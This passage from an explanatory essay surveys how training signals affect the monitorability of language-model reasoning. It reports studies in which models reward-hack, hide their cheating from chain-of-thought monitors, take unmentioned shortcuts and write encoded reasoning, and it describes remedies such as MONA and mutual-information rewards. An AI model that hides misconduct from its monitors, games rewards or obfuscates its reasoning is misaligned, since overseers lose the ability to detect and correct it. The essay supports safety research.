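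An experiment on small models supports this argument. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with an outcome reward. To see whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They also tested whether GPT-4o mini gave the same answer when it saw only the reasoning as when it also saw the question.

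During RL, the model came to depend less on its reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient for the other reader in 17. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers then trained a second model to answer without reasoning. It did about as well as the first model, and on average slightly better, on tasks where the first model's reasoning had scored low on both measures. On the other tasks, the first model did 18 points better. So the steps had become uninformative mainly on tasks the model could learn without them.

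But a problem can be hard without making the written steps necessary. Xiong and colleagues found that models were less monitorable on larger logic puzzles and harder science questions. They suggest that when a problem is too hard for a model, it may use a supplied hint without saying so. The hint lets the model answer without the steps it would otherwise need.

Language drift can occur even when a model needs the text it writes. As pretraining improves, *h* should rise on many tasks, because a stronger model can skip steps that a weaker one must write down.

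Reward can reinforce correct steps only if the model sometimes writes them. Before RL, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini for eight tasks on which reasoning had scored close to zero on both measures. The training omitted the answers, so the model had to learn the method. Without these examples, by the end of RL, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when it also had the question less than 10% of the time. This rose to nearly half the time with two or eight examples and about 75% with 512. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

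## Should the reasoning itself be rewarded?

An outcome reward improves the written steps mainly when the model needs them to reach the right answer. One remedy is to reward the steps too, as Uesato and colleagues did with some success. But many safety researchers want developers not to base rewards on the reasoning at all. They worry that if a model learns what readers like to see, its written steps will no longer show what it is doing.

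### The case for leaving it alone

A chain of thought is useful evidence partly because the model is not rewarded for tailoring it to a monitor. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read the reasoning of stronger OpenAI models on programming tasks and look for reward hacking. GPT-4o could catch far more cheating this way than by watching only the models' actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. After much more of it, the agents still cheated but left their intentions out of their reasoning.

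In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues from this result that developers should train a model on its final output and never on its reasoning, because people use the reasoning to find out that the model is misbehaving. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward and the supervised reasoning examples in o3's safety training both break this rule.

Google came across the same problem by accident. In a small training run unconnected with any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.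 In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

If the 26% rise fairly measures how many shortcuts the model took, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. Someone who just counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half. Weak pressure could have caused this, because going from 11.2% to 36.4% multiplies the odds of silence by about 4.5, which takes a reward difference of only 1.5*b* in the KL-regularized formula, or 0.15 when *b* is 0.1. This was one small run with one comparison, but it agrees with what Baker and colleagues saw.

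Training may distort a model's reasoning even when the grader can't see it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy tasks in which researchers penalized a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated. The penalty applied only to the output, but the model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too. The same weights produce both texts, so training one can change the other.

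### What the laboratories have disclosed

Anthropic has exposed Claude's reasoning to the reward function more often than it intended. Besides Opus 4 and a few Opus 4.6 episodes, Redwood Research describes a larger error that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It occurred only in computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks.

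Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judges that these errors pose no significant safety risk in a model of this ability, but that more capable models would require greater rigor. A few months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought. Errors in its processes can lead a company to break such a policy without noticing, even when it sincerely intends to follow it.

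The larger error would have been easy to find by reading 100 random inputs to the reward function, as Redwood Research suggests. If 8% of all inputs contained reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 did would be about one in 4,000. The earlier Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would almost certainly have missed it. An automated test could cover more episodes by altering only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes.

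OpenAI has made this mistake too, although Redwood Research praised the company for apparently avoiding it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found that reasoning had been graded in some RL runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

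All this makes comparisons between laboratories less clear. It supports Schoen's warning that tidy reasoning may result from training on the reasoning text, and spillover from training on outputs is another possible cause. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its output, so pressure on one shapes the other, and he doesn't mainly blame the accidents.

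Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning text when asked. Cheng points out that Gemini models, even weaker ones, do this better than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores above all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark that didn't exist when Google released the model. Finding no problems in a model's reasoning is less reassuring if the model can write whatever reasoning is wanted.

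### When the reward is wrong but never touches the reasoning

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. An October 2026 experiment also found that a flawed outcome reward can make reasoning misleading even when training neither rewards nor penalizes the reasoning text.

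Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One of each pair received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other a reward that contradicted them. There were three tasks:

- **Length.** The prompt set a word limit, and the wrong reward paid for exceeding it.
- **Judging.** The model scored two responses that people had liked equally, one from Gemini and one from Claude, and the wrong reward paid for preferring Gemini.
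- **Coding.** The prompt asked for a correct program, and the wrong reward paid only for programs that passed some tests and failed others.

Three models of 20 to 120 billion parameters hacked 87% of the time on average when trained with the wrong reward, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, a model might reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times as much. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to the model's tendency to discuss what is in its prompt. The prompt mentioned the word limit but not the reward for long answers, which the model had learned in training.

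These rewards are harsher than most accidentally flawed ones. A real test suite with gaps still accepts correct programs, but this coding reward gave them no credit. The length and judging hacks also required no written reasoning, so the result is a serious objection to relying on reasoning left out of the reward mainly for simple habits.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to describe the reward in words. They collect attempts with different scores from across training, ask a language model to guess what the reward favors, and keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn reward. They then add this description to the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. One coding model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution." If a description accurately identifies a flaw in the reward, the developer would often do better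 to fix the reward, so the method is most useful when the flaw is hard to fix or hard to spot.

### Paying for solutions that a weaker model can check

The opposite position is that models should be trained for clarity as well as correctness. In an early attempt at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether each solution was correct (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*).

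The prover was rewarded for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. For 36 + 59, the helpful prover should write out the carrying, because the verifier might reject a correct answer that followed "6 + 9 = 25". The sneaky prover might write a plausible solution that ends in 85. The researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so that it learned to reject the sneaky prover's solutions. Without the sneaky role, the helpful prover could have gained the verifier's acceptance by exploiting flaws in its judgment.

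People whose judgments were not used in training also checked the solutions under time limits. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. By contrast, training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to check. But the game improved the accuracy of the answers only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone, a shortfall the paper calls a legibility tax.

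Half is a large loss, although the figure comes from one kind of problem and from models that predate today's reasoning models. A developer could try to avoid the loss by having one model solve the problem and another write the explanation. The explanation might then be correct and easy to check without reflecting how the first model found the answer. That would be fine for a proof, where only validity matters, but of little use for finding out whether the first model had cheated.

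### Approving each step before its result is known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind introduced MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which changes when the reward arrives. In ordinary multi-step RL, a model gets credit at each step for everything that follows. With MONA, it gets credit only for that step's immediate reward and for an overseer's judgment of how promising the step looks.

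In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL taught the model to write tests that were easy to satisfy, and MONA prevented this. As a made-up example, suppose trivial tests lead to a later reward of 1, because any program passes them, while thorough tests lead to 0.6. Ordinary RL favors the trivial tests. If the overseer rates the trivial tests 0.1 and the thorough ones 0.8, MONA favors the thorough ones, even if the overseer never realizes that trivial tests could increase the model's later reward. MONA also prevented reward hacking in a second language task, which involved encoded reasoning, and in a simple grid world where an agent could block the camera monitoring it.

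If a model writes notes for its own later use, ordinary RL can make their language drift, because it rewards any private code that helps the model succeed. Under MONA, a code that the overseer can't read earns no approval, and the model gets no reward for the code's later usefulness. However, MONA treats a whole response as one step, so it does not by itself keep language from drifting within a single long chain of thought.

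The drawback is that a model can't learn the value of a step that the overseer fails to appreciate. In Silver and Sutton's example of the strange but delicious cake, MONA would reward the expert's opinion of the recipe and ignore the taste. An overseer who had dismissed AlphaGo's move 37 would have taught the program not to play it. This limit is the purpose of the method for people who want strategies to remain legible.

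### Training for monitorability

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, don't ask anyone to judge the reasoning. They reward a chain of thought for helping to predict the model's own output. For a prompt *x*, the model samples *n* pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*. The reward for pair *i* is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

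where |*o<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of the output. The first term is large when the output is likely given its own reasoning. The second is large when it would have been just as likely after the reasoning from other attempts. The average difference estimates mutual information, the amount that the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

Suppose a model attempts a programming task four times, solving it honestly twice and writing code that recognizes the tests twice. If the reasoning states the plan, the cheating code might have a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.5 across all four chains of thought. Ignoring length, the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If all four contain only "I'll solve the task", both probabilities are 0.5 and the reward is zero.

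A chain of thought written in a private code could also predict the output, so the method includes a constraint that penalizes changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. This means a phrase that used to precede honest code can't easily become a signal for cheating. The method also gives no extra reward to the most informative quarter of the attempts, which directs training toward the others.

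In one experiment, researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor.

| Further training | Cheated | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information with constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Mutual information, no constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
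| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The drop in cheating is surprising, since the reward included no term for it. The model already wrote correct code after certain chains of thought, and training made those chains of thought more common. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement. They distinguish it from revelation, in which the model cheats as before but admits it. Both seem to have happened, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

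In another experiment, the researchers first used a length penalty to shorten the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. This lowered its monitorability on graduate science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a 4-point scale. Mutual-information training on similar questions recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the token savings. It also recovered 42% of the loss on the broad MMLU-Pro benchmark and 24% on AIME, though the model had not trained on either. Task performance held steady or improved. In this experiment, however, simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with mutual-information training.

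The method also helped monitors of a model that nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting unsafe answers rose from 64% to 75%, even though the reasoning got shorter. But the reasoning's influence on the answer did not measurably increase on these safety tests, so it is unclear whether the reasoning became a better account of what caused the answer.

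Another gap in the formula is that mutual information gives no reward for admitting something a model always does, because the admission adds nothing to what the prompt already predicts. Yan and Hewitt's length models, for example, broke the word limit every time. The method should work best on misconduct that happens only sometimes.

### Teaching models to report what influenced them

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ only in an added influence: a relevant fact, a suggested answer, a request to do badly on purpose, or an incentive to misrepresent something. They then used three training methods to get models to describe the influence in their reasoning.

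In the first method, a copy of the model with extra instructions writes reasoning that describes how it used or rejected the influence. The ordinary model then learns to imitate the filtered text without seeing those instructions. The second method uses RL, with separate language-model judges scoring the reasoning and the answer. The third is on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and a better-informed copy of the model guides it. All three generally improved monitorability on twelve tasks from a separate benchmark, MonitorBench, with several monitors.

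The paper also corrects a common way of scoring such results. Suppose a model gives a suggested wrong answer 80% of the time when the prompt contains the suggestion and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The suggestion then caused at least half of the wrong answers in the first case, but nobody can tell which ones. If the monitor flags 60% of all these wrong answers, it may have caught every answer that the suggestion caused, or as few as 20% of them. The usual score is the upper limit. For one small model on logic questions, training raised the upper limit by 12 points and lowered the lower limit by 6, so the apparent progress may not have been real. Yan and Hewitt also use the usual score, but the controls never hacked on their length and judging tasks, so the two limits are the same.

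### Is rewarding disclosure different from penalizing bad thoughts?

Rewarding one behavior is arithmetically the same as penalizing its alternative. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a bonus of 0.2 for admitting a shortcut has the same effect as a penalty of 0.2 for failing to admit one.

Rewarding accurate disclosure differs from penalizing what the model writes because only the reward compares the reasoning with what the model did. A penalty for writing "I'll recognize the tests" depends only on the text, so the model can avoid it by deleting the sentence. The reward encourages the model to keep the sentence, which a monitor needs, when it is true.

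A crude bonus for confessions would still do harm. If an honest attempt succeeds 90% of the time and earns 0.9 on average, while a shortcut always passes and earns 1 plus a bonus of 0.2 for admitting it, the model gets the most reward by cheating and confessing. To avoid this, the developer must give the same bonus for a true statement that no shortcut was taken. But then the grader has to detect whether the model took a shortcut, and a grader that could do that could simply penalize the shortcut. Fu and colleagues get around this problem by planting the influence themselves, and Anwar and colleagues do so by using the model's own probabilities instead of a judge.

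Rewarding disclosure differs in kind from penalizing thoughts, but it can fail in the same way. A model could learn to sound open about the influences that developers plant and stay silent about the rest. Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in models' control over their reasoning text on science questions after adjusting for length, which is mildly reassuring. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. Earlier efforts to reward monitors' accuracy directly brought only limited, inconsistent improvements.

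### Choosing better examples before RL

Developers can also shape reasoning without rewarding it, through the supervised examples they train a model on before RL. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as RL. The researchers had expected otherwise. They caution that the result may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

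If legibility behaves like those other properties, good examples could do much to preserve it, just as training on lines of play kept the reasoning connected to the move in the chess experiments. But DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model drifted despite its clean examples, so a developer would still need to check the text throughout a long RL run.

Some researchers who would allow limited training on reasoning prefer to do it early, while the model is weaker and less aware of its situation. They also prefer to reinforce reasoning that the model already sometimes writes. Rewriting its reasoning from outside is more likely to teach it explanations unrelated to how it reaches its answers.

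### Keeping what the model learns in a written prompt

Prompt optimization avoids hidden lessons because it does not change the model's weights. A language model revises the instructions given to another model, and the procedure keeps the revisions that raise the reward. Whatever the system learns therefore has to appear in the prompt, where people can read it.

Researchers compared one such method, GEPA, with RL on three tasks whose rewards they had made easy to exploit. In the first, half the multiple-choice questions contained a hint toward a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following it. In the second, the model was rewarded for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users but not of skeptical ones. In the third, the model built chains of words and criticized its own work, and it could get a higher reward by hiding mistakes from the grader.

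Optimized prompts that led to frequent hacking described the hack in a clear majority of cases. Models that had learned to hack about as often through RL mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. For the trusting and skeptical users, the prompt included instructions to check how the user had treated earlier advice and then either confirm or deny the belief, a distinction the RL-trained models hardly ever mentioned. The researchers could also delete the exploitative instructions and keep the useful ones, which generally reduced hacking, though leftover wording sometimes still encouraged it.

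On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as RL. The researchers narrowed the gap by giving GEPA attempts from an RL-trained model, even without that model's reasoning. Some skills may be hard to put into instructions. The prompt also won't include a hack that the model already performs without being told. The researchers chose tasks where hacking takes little reasoning, which favors the prompt in the comparison.

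Like Yan and Hewitt's reward descriptions, an optimized prompt shows in words what a reward favors. Developers can read the prompt to inspect the reward before using that reward for RL, even if they don't intend to use the prompt in the final system.

### The signals side by side

The results below come from different models and tasks, so the rows can't be ranked against one another.

| Training signal | What it rewards | Observed effect on readability or monitoring | Observed effect on accuracy or behavior |
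|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | Right answers and correct tags | Poor readability, some mixed languages | AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% |
| Added language reward (7B model) | Words in one language | Language stayed consistent | Mathematics about the same, programming slightly lower |
| Misspecified outcome reward | Results that contradict the instructions | Monitor flagged 18% of hacks | Hacking at 87%, against 5% for controls |
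| Shortcut penalty that reached the reasoning | Not appearing to take shortcuts | Unmentioned share of shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Signs of shortcuts rose by 26% |
| Prover-verifier game | Right answers that a small model accepts | People checked solutions more accurately | About half the gain from rewarding answers alone |
| MONA | An overseer's approval of each step | Prevented a hack that relied on encoded reasoning | Prevented multi-step hacks, but can't reward value the overseer misses |
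| Mutual information, after compression | Reasoning that predicts the output | Recovered 24% to 56% of lost monitorability | Held steady or improved |
| Mutual information, after training to hide cheating | Reasoning that predicts the output | Share of cheating caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4% | Correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6% |
| Prompt optimization | Written instructions that raise the reward | Prompt usually described the hack | Less reward than RL on two of three tasks |
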